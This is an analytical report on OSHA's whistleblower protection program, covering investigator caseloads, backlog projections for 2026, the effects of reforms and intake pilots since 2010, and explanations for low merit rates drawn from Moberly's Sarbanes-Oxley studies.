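At the end of February 2020, OSHA had 84 investigator positions, 77 of them filled, including one whose holder was on military leave. It hired one more investigator in May and planned to add another in June, which would leave five vacancies. The number of complaints per investigator over the four months rose from 41 to 53. It rose in every region, but the regions differed by much more than that, with 35 in Boston and 94 in San Francisco.

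Investigators screened new complaints before working on open cases, so the surge delayed investigations unrelated to the pandemic. By the end of May, staff had closed 2,220 of the 4,101 complaints at screening, after an average of 10 days. They had sent 568 to state agencies, docketed 1,133, and not yet decided on the other 180.

The investigators told the auditors that nobody should have more than 20 open investigations. They reported caseloads of 15 to 40 in 2019 and 19 to 45 in 2020, depending on the region. These figures come from interviews with only three investigators and one supervisor, which could easily have left out the offices with the lightest and heaviest caseloads.

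The range seems about right given OSHA's other data. In 2019 OSHA docketed 3,091 cases and completed the same number. If cases took an average of 279 days, as in early 2020, about 2,360 would have been open at any given time, or about 31 for each of the 77 investigators.

In 2020, investigators considered a caseload of 20 open cases each manageable. With that caseload and the same number of completions, the average investigation would have taken about six months, or about twice the 90 days that section 11(c) allows. To average 90 days, investigators could have had only about 10 open cases each, which is within the range of 5 to 12 that officials had given GAO in 2008.

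The auditors recommended that OSHA fill the five vacancies, evaluate a faster screening process it was testing in the New York region, and spread complaints more evenly among investigators. Before the pandemic, OSHA had moved some old cases from overloaded regions to others, but it hadn't moved the new complaints. Investigators already did most of their work by phone and email, so distance was little obstacle. OSHA agreed with all three recommendations and had already asked Congress for 10 more investigators for fiscal 2021.

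The auditors warned that the surge could make delays even worse. It increased the number of open cases, but only temporarily. OSHA docketed 326 more cases than it completed in fiscal 2020, then completed 543 more than it docketed in 2021, when new cases fell to 2,556. In 2023 the program had 145 full-time equivalents, a fifth more than in 2020, and completed 406 more cases than it docketed.

### Open cases in 2026

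The planned shortfall for 2026 is more than twice the 2020 shortfall. OSHA expected to complete 2,574 cases in 2026, 21% fewer than in 2025. If it docketed 3,352 cases again, the number of open cases would grow by 778.

OSHA docketed 107 more cases than it completed in 2025, and it reports the year's "inventory reduction" as -7.0%. It doesn't explain the minus sign, but it most likely means the inventory of open cases grew, because the same table reports a fall in the oldest cases as a positive number. If 107 cases were 7% of the inventory, OSHA had about 1,530 open cases at the start of 2025 and 1,640 at the end.

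That estimate is plausible given that about 2,360 cases were open in 2019. Over 2020, 2021 and 2023 combined, OSHA completed about 620 more cases than it docketed, which would have reduced that number to about 1,740, leaving aside changes in 2022 and 2024. The estimate would also mean that an average investigation took about six months in 2025, compared with nine in early 2020. OSHA may therefore have actually become faster, which the ages of pending cases alone could not establish.

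Adding 778 cases would bring the inventory to about 2,400, slightly above the 2019 level, and undo most of that progress in a single year. With 114 staff remaining, that would be about 21 open cases per person, up from 12 at the end of 2025. At the planned rate, OSHA would need about 11 months to work through the full inventory.

OSHA may well complete more cases than it planned. The forecast of 2,574 was already in the 2026 budget request, which predates the 2025 results, and OSHA repeated it unchanged in the 2027 justification. If each employee completed as many cases as in 2025, the total would be about 2,620 and the inventory would grow by about 730 cases. At the higher 2020 rate, the inventory would grow by fewer than 400.

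OSHA's targets for 2026 also conflict with one another. It aimed for no change in the inventory, but with 2,574 completions, new cases would have to fall by 23%, and OSHA says the number of docketed cases has stayed steady. Its 260-day target for the average age of open cases fits much better with a growing backlog.

### Whether more staff would help

One objection is that OSHA's problem is bad management, and that more investigators would just produce more badly run investigations. The inspector general's 2010 recommendations mostly support this view, since they were to improve supervision, caseload management, monitoring and guidance (The Washington Times, 2010). If bad management were the main constraint, cases completed per employee should vary a lot with the quality of management.

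| Fiscal year | Cases completed | FTE | Completed per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,091 | 126 | 24.5 |
| 2020 | 3,122 | 120 | 26.0 |
| 2023 | 3,649 | 145 | 25.2 |
| 2025 | 3,245 | 141 | 23.0 |
| 2026 (plan) | 2,574 | 114 | 22.6 |

The number of cases completed per staff member has barely varied. Between 2020 and 2023, staff grew by 21% and completions by 17%, close to what one would expect if headcount limited completions. The rate was somewhat lower in 2025, even though OSHA had set up special teams to clear its oldest cases. Old cases may take more work to finish, so the lower rate doesn't show that the teams failed.

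The management view looks better over a longer period. OSHA closed about 27 cases per investigator in 2007, 31 in 2014, 38 in 2018 and 41 in 2020. Between 2014 and 2018 it lost 24% of its investigators but completed only 7% fewer cases. Sarbanes-Oxley cases, which take the most work, fell from 13% of closed cases to 5%, which could explain part of the increase since 2007. Investigators may also have done less on each case. These figures can't show whether investigators became more efficient or less thorough, because a dismissal counts as a completed case whether or not anyone called the worker's witnesses.

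Delays grew despite the extra output. Bloomberg Law linked the longer waits and a drop in closed cases to rising complaints and the loss of investigators. The number of completed cases fell by 13% from 2017 to 2018, although it had risen slightly the year before.

Better management could have reduced the differences between regions. Moving complaints from San Francisco to Boston in 2020 would have cost little, and training supervisors doesn't require many new positions. But spreading the work evenly would still have left each investigator with about 31 open cases.

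If new cases in fiscal 2026 stay at their 2025 level, each of the 114 staff would have to complete 29 cases to keep up. That is 13% more than the number completed per person in the best year in the table.

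## Before-and-after evidence from OSHA's reforms

OSHA's reforms since 2010 have probably made its case files more complete, and in 2025 the agency cleared many of its oldest cases. But the share of workers who won or settled did not clearly rise after any of the reforms. The effect of any single reform is hard to isolate because OSHA usually changed several things at once and published few evaluations.

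### The reorganization of 2010 to 2012

In 2010 David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said he did not believe that the vast majority of retaliation complaints lacked merit. Johnson's *‘We haven’t done a good job’* reports that he blamed institutional, administrative and legislative barriers for the low success rate. Lloyd Chinn, a lawyer who represents employers, replied that nobody had shown OSHA's decisions to be wrong. If Michaels was right, removing the barriers should have led to more merit findings or settlements.

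After GAO's critical report that September, Michaels promised to train every investigator and supervisor within 18 months, set performance measures and buy new equipment, according to the Department of Labor. In December, OSHA finished an internal review, *OSHA's Whistleblower Protection Program Review* (Lucero, Mahlum and Wulff, 2010). Three assistant regional administrators wrote it, though the regions' independence was one of GAO's main criticisms.

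OSHA published a new manual in September 2011 and gave the program its own budget line from fiscal 2012. In late 2012 it turned the national whistleblower office into a directorate. Advocacy groups had asked for a separate national office with its own staff and the power to standardize investigations. They got part of that, but investigators still worked for the regions.

The closest match between a reform and a result is in supervision. According to GAO, OSHA put every investigator under a regional supervisor who had formal investigator training. In the inspector general's audits, missing supervisory reviews were much rarer in 2014 than in 2009. But supervisors in Region IX, which had the same reforms, still often skipped these reviews.

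Investigations got slower over the same period, even though OSHA had hired more investigators. The new manual may have contributed, because it required two steps that make an investigation fairer but take time. Investigators had to try to interview every complainant, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates whistleblower manual*, and to give workers a copy of the employer's submissions, according to OSHA.

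The manual also announced that OSHA would accept complaints online. Complaints rose by 29% between 2014 and 2018, an increase that OSHA's *Complaint Intake Pilot* (2020) links to the online form. Most of them were incomplete, lacked a required element or fell outside OSHA's statutes. By making filing easier, the form thus helped create the screening burden that OSHA spent the next decade trying to reduce.

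Outcomes hardly changed. The share of workers who won or settled rose slightly, although merit findings, counted separately from settlements, became rarer. This is some evidence for Chinn's view, but Congress never removed the legislative barriers. A 2010 bill would originally have given section 11(c) complainants 180 days to file and a right to a hearing. Its sponsors dropped those provisions, and the bill still failed.

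### Which recommendations OSHA carried out

GAO lists 9 of its 13 recommendations from 2009 and 2010 as implemented. The table combines GAO's status records for the two reports.

| Report | Recommendation | Implemented | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Record screened-out complaints and the reasons | Yes | New database field in October 2010 |
| 2009 | Make regions accountable for accurate data | Yes | Redesigned database and rules in the 2011 manual |
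| 2009 | Clarify the criteria for audits of regions | Yes | The 2011 manual supplies the criteria |
| 2009 | Have outsiders conduct those audits | Yes | A national office joins full regional audits, which are optional |
| 2009 | Send complete audit reports to headquarters | Yes | New audit directive in September 2010 |
| 2009 | Set interim deadlines for audits | No | Regions only report that an audit has begun |
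| 2009 | Set minimum equipment standards | No | OSHA bought new laptops but set no standard |
| 2009 | Independently check the Review Board's case data | No | New system with data checks, but no outside review |
| 2010 | Train all investigators | Yes | Untrained investigators completed the basic courses |
| 2010 | Train supervisors | Yes | All regional supervisors received training |
| 2010 | Track the program's spending and staff | Yes | Separate budget line from fiscal 2012 |
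| 2010 | Write an action plan to strengthen national control | Yes | New directorate and manual |
| 2010 | Set goals and performance measures | No | Two measures in 2014, without baselines or targets |

"Implemented" means only that OSHA took the recommended step, whether or not it worked. GAO noted that independent audits might still be rare because OSHA didn't require full audits of its regional offices.

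Similarly, GAO closed its recommendation on the action plan partly because of the new directorate. Yet in 2021 the regions were still handling unanswered complaints in different ways, according to *Whistleblower Complaint Screening Pilot* (2021), a notice from OSHA's Atlanta region.

Department of Labor OIG (2010) recommended performance measures, an updated manual, better monitoring and experts on particular statutes. Five years later, OIG's auditors found that OSHA had still not put the performance measures in place, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles. Their seven new recommendations again included performance measures and a current manual.

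All three recommendations from the August 2020 pandemic audit are now closed, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. One was to fill five investigator vacancies. EHS Daily Advisor's *Labor OIG Audits OSHA’s COVID-19 Whistleblower Enforcement* reports that OSHA said it had approved hiring five mediation coordinators instead.

OSHA also said it would keep moving cases between regions until caseloads were reasonably balanced. In fiscal 2025 it still needed special teams for old cases that had piled up in some regions, so the balancing had either not gone far enough or not lasted.

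### Guidance on reasonable cause

Under OSHA's 2022 manual, reasonable cause requires somewhat less evidence than a worker needs to win at a hearing. Investigators who had been applying the hearing standard should therefore have found merit more often. But in fiscal 2023, the first full year under the manual, the share of merit findings fell to its lowest level since at least 2005.

This doesn't show that the guidance failed. The number of merit findings was small, and employers may have settled more of the strong cases. According to OSHA, the manual also incorporates earlier memos and pilot programs, so 2022 isn't a clean starting point. Guidance to investigators can't by itself raise the number of section 11(c) merit findings, because a case counts as one only if the government's lawyers file a lawsuit.

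### Mediation and early exits

OSHA issued its current mediation procedures in February 2019, according to its list of policy documents. In 2026 it planned to centralize the mediation team to give all eligible cases access to mediation, which suggests that some had lacked it.

Settlements did not visibly jump after 2019, and OSHA's outcome tables don't separate mediated settlements from others. One percentage point of determinations is about 32 cases a year, so mediation could have produced several dozen extra settlements without a noticeable change in the data. Some mediated cases would have settled without mediation.

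In August 2016 OSHA's San Francisco region began testing a program that let workers leave the investigation early and go before a judge. Workers qualified if their statute allowed a fresh hearing and 30 or 60 days had passed since filing, according to JD Supra's *OSHA Tests New Program to Expedite Whistleblower Claims*. When it announced the program, OSHA acknowledged that its investigations could take time, Insurance Journal (2016) reported.

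San Francisco was a good place to try this, because most of its complaints fell outside section 11(c). But two years later its average caseload was still far above the national average. Few workers may have used the option, or the caseload might have been even higher without it.

OSHA later adopted the procedure nationally as expedited case processing. When a worker uses it to reach a judge, the case can appear as a dismissal in OSHA's tables, so wider use would make the outcome figures look worse.

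### The intake pilots

In May 2020, OSHA's New York region (Region II) began a one-year test of faster screening. Before then, staff had to formally screen every complaint, even incomplete ones. Under the pilot, they could instead write to workers whose complaints were late, lacked basic information, or belonged with another agency. If a worker didn't reply within 10 days, staff closed the complaint. The pilot covered only complaints under section 11(c) and the laws on shipping containers and asbestos in schools.

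The nearest thing to a measured effect is the average time to screen a complaint, which the Atlanta notice gives for each region.

| Region | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Known changes to intake by September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | New closing letters, tested in 2015 |
| New York | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Intake pilot from May 2020 |
| Philadelphia | 29 | 10 | 9 | 16 | – |
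| Atlanta | 15 | 28 | 20 | 27 | – |
| Chicago | 23 | 9 | 9 | 7 | Asked to copy New York in May 2020 |
| Dallas | 9 | 23 | 19 | 12 | New closing letters from August 2020 |
| Kansas City | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Denver | 14 | 9 | 8 | 7 | – |
| San Francisco | 46 | 9 | 6 | 6 | Asked to copy New York in June 2020 |
| Seattle | 26 | 6 | 10 | 8 | Asked to copy New York in June 2020 |
| National | 16 | 13 | 11 | 12 | – |

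New York's average fell by one day while the national average rose by one, so the pilot might have saved about two days, but it could easily have saved none. The pilot ran for only the last five months of the fiscal year, and Denver improved by as much as New York with no known pilot. New York had also screened complaints faster in 2018, two years before the pilot. The pandemic also changed the mix of complaints, and staff closed COVID-19 complaints more quickly than others.

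Other regions sought to adopt the pilot before its results were in. Six days after it began, Hauter (2020), in *Triage Pilot Memo for Acceptance*, asked for Chicago to adopt it. Goto (2020), in *Complaint Intake Pilot*, made a similar request for San Francisco and Seattle in June. These requests make those regions less useful as a comparison group.

The closing letters in Boston and Dallas, which went to workers whom staff couldn't reach, could lower the average without anyone working faster. Atlanta, which planned to copy the approach in April 2021, had been giving these workers 10 days to respond before closing the complaint. Under the new procedure, it would record the complaint as closed on the day it sent the letter. If a third of workers never responded, that change alone would cut the average by more than three days.

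Atlanta did have a better reason to change the letters, since the old ones could mislead workers into thinking they had lost their chance to file. Its average had apparently dropped from 27 days to 17 before the new letters began, so anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison with 2020 would have wrongly credited the letters with that drop.

OSHA designed a better test with its *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Pilot* (2023). The pilot let any region try closing complaints without an interview, a practice OSHA now uses nationally. Regions that stayed out had to mark the complaints they would have closed this way, which gave OSHA a control group. The evaluation was supposed to cover the time saved, the accuracy of the closures, any harm to workers, and how many workers called back and then had their complaints docketed.

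The regions chose whether to take part, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A separate pilot on referrals to state agencies also began in the Chicago region before the year ended. Still, this evaluation could have resolved most of the questions that the New York figures can't.

OSHA made the procedure permanent in March 2026, after finding that the pilot had sorted complaints efficiently and with "a sufficient level of accuracy". The federal directive, reproduced by Alaska OSH, gives no error rate or estimate of the time saved. Even the number of callbacks would understate the errors, because some workers with valid complaints won't read the letter or won't know that the agency is wrong. A new statute would increase the risk of error, since staff have to recognize from the complaint alone that it applies.

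The permanent version gives workers 15 days to respond instead of 10. It also requires OSHA to audit a sample of closures after one year, so the first audit is due from March 2027.

### The 2025 results

OSHA reported its largest improvements for fiscal 2025. It set up two "Tiger Teams" to investigate old cases that had accumulated in some regions and rebalanced its investigation teams. The backlog of the oldest cases fell by 24%, against a target of 3%. By OSHA's figures, the average age of open cases fell from 187 days to 151.

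OSHA also introduced automated tracking and a new process for requests for review, the internal appeals under section 11(c). Open requests fell by 61%, and their average age fell from 332 days to 85.

The improvement in reviews looks real. If OSHA's figures compare the start and end of the fiscal year, any request open at both points was at least a year old by the end. The requests still open then averaged 85 days old, so at most about 23% of them could have been that old. Since the number of open requests also fell 61%, OSHA must have closed at least nine in ten of those it started the year with. It doesn't report how many of those workers won their reviews. None did in 2007, so faster reviews may often just mean that workers are refused sooner.

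OSHA points out that it did this while its overall staff was shrinking, but the whistleblower program's staff grew that year. OSHA also says that filling vacancies improved productivity, but the average employee completed fewer cases than in 2023, perhaps because the older cases took more work.

The revised online complaint form is harder to judge. It redirects people to another agency if OSHA can't help them. OSHA sought approval for a revision in February 2024 (*Regulations Containing Procedures for Handling of Retaliation Complaints*, 2024). It argues that the form screens out only complaints outside its jurisdiction, because complaints have fallen while the number of docketed cases has stayed steady.

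That test is too weak to detect a mistake. OSHA expects about 424 fewer complaints in 2026. Even if the form screened out valid complaints as often as invalid ones, OSHA would docket only about 100 fewer cases. Docketed cases have varied by several hundred from one year to the next, so nobody would notice a drop that small.

### Why closing old cases lowers pending age

The fall in the age of pending cases doesn't show that new cases moved faster. Suppose an office has 100 open cases. Ninety-five are ordinary cases that arrive steadily and take exactly 300 days each, so their average age is 150 days. The other five are stuck and have an average age of 900 days.

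| | Cases | Average age | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 95 | 150 | 14,250 |
| Stuck cases | 5 | 900 | 4,500 |
| All open cases | 100 | 187.5 | 18,750 |

If a special team closes the five stuck cases, the average age of open cases drops from 187.5 days to 150, but a worker who files the next morning will still wait 300 days. The office normally closes about 116 cases a year, so adding the five old ones would raise that year's average completion time from 300 days to 325.

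OSHA's actual drop, from 187 days to 151, is almost the same size. If OSHA had about 1,530 open cases at the start of the year, as its inventory figures suggest, closing about 75 cases that averaged 900 days could explain the whole drop. OSHA doesn't report how many cases the Tiger Teams closed or how old those cases were.

Closing those cases was still worthwhile, because a worker who has waited two and a half years needs a decision more urgently than one who filed last month.

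### Whether faster closing meant more dismissals

An investigator under pressure to clear old cases might dismiss some that deserved more work. OSHA doesn't seem to have published outcomes for 2025, so there are no data to test this.

OSHA closed many more cases in 2023 than in 2022. The increase included 3.3 additional dismissals for each additional settlement, compared with 2.4 dismissals per settlement for 2018 to 2023 as a whole. The additional cases may simply have been weaker.

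Annual totals might not reveal the problem even if OSHA published them. If the Tiger Teams had closed 100 old cases and dismissed every one, the national dismissal rate would have risen only from about 57% to 58%. Checking the teams' work would require reading the case files. OSHA plans to require recorded interviews in all investigations, which would make such an audit easier.

OSHA's targets do little to protect investigators from pressure to hurry. All three performance measures in its latest budget concern the age or number of open cases, not the quality of investigations.

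The targets are also looser than what OSHA has just achieved. They are a pending age of 260 days for 2026 and 185 for 2027, and a 2.5% cut in the oldest cases each year. OSHA may have good reason to expect slower work with fewer staff. The 2027 figure may not be comparable with earlier ones. If the other 24 statutes move to the new Office of Civil Rights, the figure will cover only section 11(c) cases, which have tended to finish sooner, so pending age could fall because of the transfer alone.

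## Outside studies of why few complainants win

Two-thirds of the workers who lost corporate fraud complaints at OSHA in the early 2000s lost at least partly on a legal point, such as missing the deadline or reporting the wrong kind of misconduct. Congress and the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board later loosened several of those rules, but OSHA did not find merit more often. Narrow legal readings therefore can't fully explain a merit rate near 1%.

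### Five explanations and what each predicts

Lawyers, officials, advocates and researchers have offered five main explanations, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Filing is free, so many claims are weak | Judges also rule mostly for employers, and other free complaint systems have similarly low success rates |
| Employers settle the strong claims first | Settlements far outnumber merit findings, and rise as merit findings fall |
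| Investigators misapply the legal test | Workers do much better before judges on the same factual questions, and clearer guidance helps |
| The department reads the law's coverage too narrowly | Many workers lose on legal points, and more of them win once the law broadens |
| Investigators have too little time per case | Workers do better when investigators have fewer cases |

### Moberly's study of Sarbanes-Oxley cases

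*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) tested most of these explanations on complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 corporate fraud law. Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, used a freedom of information request to get OSHA's decisions on every complaint filed from August 2002 to July 2005. He also collected every Sarbanes-Oxley decision by the department's administrative law judges up to June 2006.

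The decisions covered 491 workers at OSHA and 237 before the judges. Coders, mostly law students, recorded more than 100 details of each case, including the reasons for the decision. In 52 OSHA cases coded by more than one person, the coders agreed on about 96% of entries. Studying every case avoids the bias of relying on published court opinions, but the coders could record only the reasons that officials had written down.

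OSHA ruled on 361 complaints and found for the worker in 13 (3.6%). The judges ruled on 93 cases and found for the worker in 6 (6.5%). These percentages exclude settlements and withdrawals, so they are higher than they would be as shares of all determinations.

The table gives the reasons for rulings against workers. A decision could rest on more than one reason, so the first three rows add up to more than 100%.

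| Reason the worker lost | OSHA (324 cases) | Judges (83 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a deadline or broke another procedural rule | 21% | 40% |
| Claim fell outside the law's scope | 50% | 67% |
| Evidence on the employer's motive favored the employer | 45% | 24% |
| Evidence on motive was the only reason | 33% | 5% |

The 90-day filing deadline accounted for about a third of the judges' rulings against workers. In one case, the company had agreed not to raise the deadline while the two sides discussed a settlement, but the judge still dismissed the complaint as late. OSHA and the judges extended the deadline for only one worker, who had contacted the wrong agencies first and filed two days late. She won at both levels, but the Review Board later overturned her victory. Nobody knows how many of the other late complaints would have succeeded.

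### Three years without a merit finding

Workers did even worse after the study ended. In a follow-up, *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (2012), Moberly reported that OSHA had ruled on 1,260 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints by the end of 2011 and found for the worker in 23 (1.8%). From fiscal 2006 to 2008, OSHA ruled for employers 488 times in a row.

Other counts differ slightly. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported 25 merit findings by June 2010. *Whistleblower Update*, published by Vedder Price, a law firm that represents employers, counted 21 over ten years. OSHA sometimes revises its past totals, which may explain the differences.

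Subtracting the first study's figures from the ten-year totals gives a separate result for the later years. OSHA's recent tables add a third period.

| Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | Rulings | Merit findings | Merit share of rulings | Settlements | Merit or settled, as a share of rulings and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed August 2002 to July 2005 | 361 | 13 | 3.6% | 57 | 17% |
| Later cases, to December 2011 | 899 | 10 | 1.1% | 261 | 23% |
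| Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 475 | 9 | 1.9% | 156 | 26% |

Chance can't explain why complainants lost 488 rulings in a row. At the earlier rate of 3.6%, OSHA would have found merit in about 18 of them.

Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, blamed the people in charge. He told the Center for Public Integrity that some Labor Department officials under President George W. Bush had shown "unabashed hostility to employee rights." Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA for much of that period, said he disagreed "100 percent" and pointed out that workers could take a dismissed complaint to a judge.

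The timing gives Devine's view some support. OSHA upheld four Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and rejected 87 in the nine months to June 2010, before Congress changed the law or OSHA replaced its 2003 manual. But four cases are too few to prove much, and new leadership did not produce a lasting rise in the merit rate. OSHA's lowest merit rate across all statutes since 2005 came in 2023, under a Democratic administration.

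### Who and what the law covers

Lynne Bernabei, an employment lawyer, told the Center for Public Integrity that the department's reading of Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected the Enron whistleblowers who inspired the law. Dworkin's *SOX and Whistleblowing* similarly argued that the law gave whistleblowers an "illusion of protection".

Employers' lawyers thought the limits were reasonable. Renee Phillips, who defends companies, said workers should face hurdles because accusing a company of covering up fraud is a serious charge. Others argued that a problem involving a few thousand dollars would not matter to shareholders of a company with hundreds of millions in revenue.

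The judges disagreed about what counted as a protected report. One ruled against an employee who had correctly reported accounting errors, because the employee couldn't connect them to a fraud on shareholders. Another protected a worker who had reported a colleague for using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring coworkers. The judge reasoned that the sculptor must have used the mail or wires, so the conduct could be mail or wire fraud.

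How workers described the misconduct seems to have affected whether OSHA considered their reports protected. OSHA cited the lack of a protected report in 45 of the 201 cases where the alleged misconduct fit none of the study's fraud or securities categories, but in only 2 of the 36 cases where the worker alleged a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Some of the 45 workers had probably reported something the law was not meant to cover, but others may have seen real fraud and not known which law it broke.

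In October 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provisions, complained to Labor Secretary Hilda Solis that her department had dismissed more than 1,000 of about 1,600 cases. In their letter, reprinted by the River Cities' Reader (2010), they said many of these workers had lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. They had made a stronger claim in an earlier letter, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2008), in which they said the department was using an "overly restrictive interpretation" to dismiss most complaints.

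Moberly's figures don't support that stronger claim if it refers to subsidiaries. OSHA cited subsidiary status in about 5 of the 324 early losses with a stated reason. The judges cited it in 10 of 83, though some of those companies had foreign parents. OSHA may have followed the judges' approach. It rejected 25 complaints for naming an uncovered employer in the first nine months of 2005, compared with 23 in the first two years of decisions.

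If OSHA later applied the subsidiary rule as often as the judges had, the rule would explain about 90 of the 718 dismissals between the end of the study and June 2010. That is enough to justify the word "many", but most of the dismissals would remain unexplained.

The years after 2010 provide a better test. That year's Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, explicitly covered subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's accounts. It also doubled the filing deadline from 90 days to 180, according to Seyfarth's *Top 10 SOX Whistleblower Cases of 2010* (2011). Moberly found that a slightly longer deadline would have mattered in 46% of the cases that judges rejected as late.

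In 2011 the Review Board, with five new members, broadened the law further. According to Moberly, workers no longer had to tie their report "definitively and specifically" to securities fraud or show that the fraud was large enough to matter to investors. Vedder Price predicted these changes would end employers' long run of success.

Merit findings did not recover even though the law had become much broader. From 2018 to 2023, they made up 1.9% of rulings, about half the rate of the first three years. The broader law could have encouraged weaker complaints as well as strong ones, or led employers to settle the strong ones. But if narrow coverage had been the main reason OSHA rejected good claims, broadening the law should have raised the share of merit findings somewhat.

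### Whether the claims were weak

Daniel Westman, a corporate lawyer and the lead author of a book on whistleblower law, told the Center for Public Integrity that many complainants misunderstood Sarbanes-Oxley or tried to stretch it. Defense lawyers liked to cite a worker who claimed its protection after complaining about workplace ventilation. A judge dismissed the claim because it had nothing to do with fraud or protecting investors.

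The director of OSHA's whistleblower office also suggested that early complainants had been testing the limits of a new law. Moberly reasoned that if this were true, workers and their lawyers should have learned from the first defeats, and fewer complaints should have failed on legal points over time. Instead, OSHA rejected more and more complaints as outside the law's scope, and the judges' use of legal grounds did not clearly decline.

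That is good evidence against a simple explanation based on learning, but it doesn't show that the claims were strong. Most workers presumably file only one retaliation complaint, so they have little chance to learn. The judges were also narrowing the law during those years, which could have made a complaint of the same quality more likely to fail.

The judges' rulings appear to support the weak-claims explanation. Six workers won before a judge, but at least one of them had already won at OSHA, so the judges overturned OSHA in a worker's favor in at most 5 of 93 rulings. Another caveat is that one of the six won by default because the employer didn't appear. However, the judges held a factual hearing in only 28% of the cases they decided, so they did not reassess the evidence in most cases. Workers won just under one in five of the cases with a hearing.

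Results from other complaint systems suggest that free filing alone doesn't explain such low rates. Workers can also file discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for free, and in fiscal 2003 to 2005 the commission found reasonable cause in 11% of the sex discrimination charges and 9% of the disability charges it decided. OSHA found for 9.8% of workers under the aviation law, which has the same burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, though nuclear workers did worse than Sarbanes-Oxley complainants.

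A higher settlement rate at OSHA doesn't explain the gap with the commission either, because the commission's charges settled slightly more often (15%) than Sarbanes-Oxley complaints did at OSHA (12%). These comparisons are rough because the agencies apply different laws, and a bank employee alleging fraud may have a harder case to prove than a worker alleging sex discrimination.

### Whether investigators applied the wrong test

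Moberly's most serious criticism concerns 121 complaints that met every other legal requirement, so OSHA only had to decide whether the employer had punished the worker because of the report. On that question, Sarbanes-Oxley uses the contributing-factor test, in which the employer bears the heavier burden.

| Stage of the test | OSHA | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that turned only on motive | 121 | 9 |
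| Worker showed that the report contributed | 37 | 6 |
| Employer then failed to prove its defense, so the worker won | 13 | 5 |
| Share of these cases that workers won | 10.7% | 55.6% |

OSHA's results look odd because the test strongly favors workers and OSHA needed only reasonable cause to find for them. More than two-thirds of workers failed at the first and easier step. When workers passed it, employers met their demanding burden of proof 65% of the time.

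But the judges' 55.6% comes from nine cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%, and even 21% is well above OSHA's rate. The cases were not random, though. The judges tended to look for a legal reason to reject a claim, even when OSHA had decided it on the facts. The few claims they couldn't reject that way were probably stronger than the average claim OSHA decided.

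OSHA's 2003 manual was a plausible source of error, because its general chapters described the tougher section 11(c) test and only the Sarbanes-Oxley chapter gave the right one. Decision letters also focused heavily on the worker's faults. When OSHA rejected a claim on motive alone, 48% of the letters cited misconduct such as insubordination and 44% cited poor performance. Only 6% discussed how soon the punishment followed the report, and 5% discussed whether witnesses were credible.

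An investigator could have considered these questions without mentioning them in the letter. But investigators often heard the employer's account without the worker's reply. Before April 2006, OSHA did not have to tell workers what the employer had said in response to their complaint, a situation Devine compared to "boxing with a ghost".

The test seems to have confused people outside OSHA too. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, a group of senators later wrote to Labor Secretary Thomas Perez to support two Review Board rulings on how to apply it. The senators argued that Congress had deliberately split the test into two steps to make it easier for workers to get relief.

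The merit rate did not rise after the manual was corrected in 2011, which suggests that the wrong test was not the main problem. OSHA's tables for 2018 to 2023 show that, of the complaints it either found to have merit or dismissed, 1.5% had merit under section 11(c) and 2.5% under all the other statutes. Most of those other statutes have the test that favors workers, so one might expect a much larger difference. Investigators may still be applying the two tests in much the same way, or the strongest claims under those statutes may settle or go to court before OSHA rules.

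### How many strong claims settle first

The Sarbanes-Oxley figures fit the settlement explanation fairly well. Settlements outnumbered merit findings by about four to one in the first period and by more than 17 to one from 2018 to 2023. Most of the increase in the combined success rate came before 2012, so the broader law probably wasn't the main cause.

OSHA has argued that settlements should count as merit findings, but lawyers who handle these cases told the Center for Public Integrity that a settlement might bring a worker only a letter of recommendation. For the first period, the success rate would be 17% if every settlement counted as a valid claim and 3% if none did. Moberly asked the department how much the settlements had paid, but it had not fully answered when he published.

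Early settlements can't easily explain why workers did better before judges than at OSHA on questions of motive. Settlements removed 18% of the cases before judges and 12% of those at OSHA. If settling mainly removes strong claims, the judges should have had fewer of them left to decide.

### What the pandemic complaints show about workload

PEER (2010) argued in a letter to Solis that OSHA's whistleblower staff had barely grown while new laws extended the program's coverage to 75 million more workers in a decade. That number overstates the extra work, because Sarbanes-Oxley covered 42 million of those workers but produced only 491 complaints in its first three years. But those complaints took more work than most, and OSHA received no extra money to hire investigators who knew securities law.

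The average Sarbanes-Oxley investigation grew from 92 days in fiscal 2003 to 127 in fiscal 2005, and then workers stopped winning altogether. Letting cases run longer was therefore not enough to help workers, though investigators may not have spent more hours on each case, since the cases may just have waited longer for attention.

During the pandemic, complaints surged while the number of staff fell. NELP found that by August 2020 OSHA had closed 54% of the 1,744 pandemic complaints without an investigation. OSHA had passed on another 680 complaints, 568 of them to state agencies. NELP could not tell whether any of the few cases OSHA had resolved ended well for the worker.

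OSHA cited much the same closures as an achievement. Loren Sweatt, then the agency's principal deputy assistant secretary, said OSHA had already processed more than half of the pandemic complaints, according to Law360's *OSHA Whistleblower Claims Jump Amid Virus, Watchdog Says*. The figure doesn't show whether the closures were correct. Some workers will have agreed to close a complaint that OSHA had no power to investigate, and others may have given up a good claim.

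NELP's strongest argument was about the law rather than the count. It wanted Congress to give section 11(c) complainants hearings and access to federal court, and to double the number of investigators.

Heavier workloads did not visibly change the outcomes of docketed cases. The settlement rate stayed steady through the pandemic surge and the hiring that followed, and merit findings were rarest in 2023, after staff numbers had grown. Investigators may have been so overloaded throughout that even the added staff did not give them enough time. There is strong evidence that they skip important steps, but only weak evidence that more time would lead to more wins for complainants.

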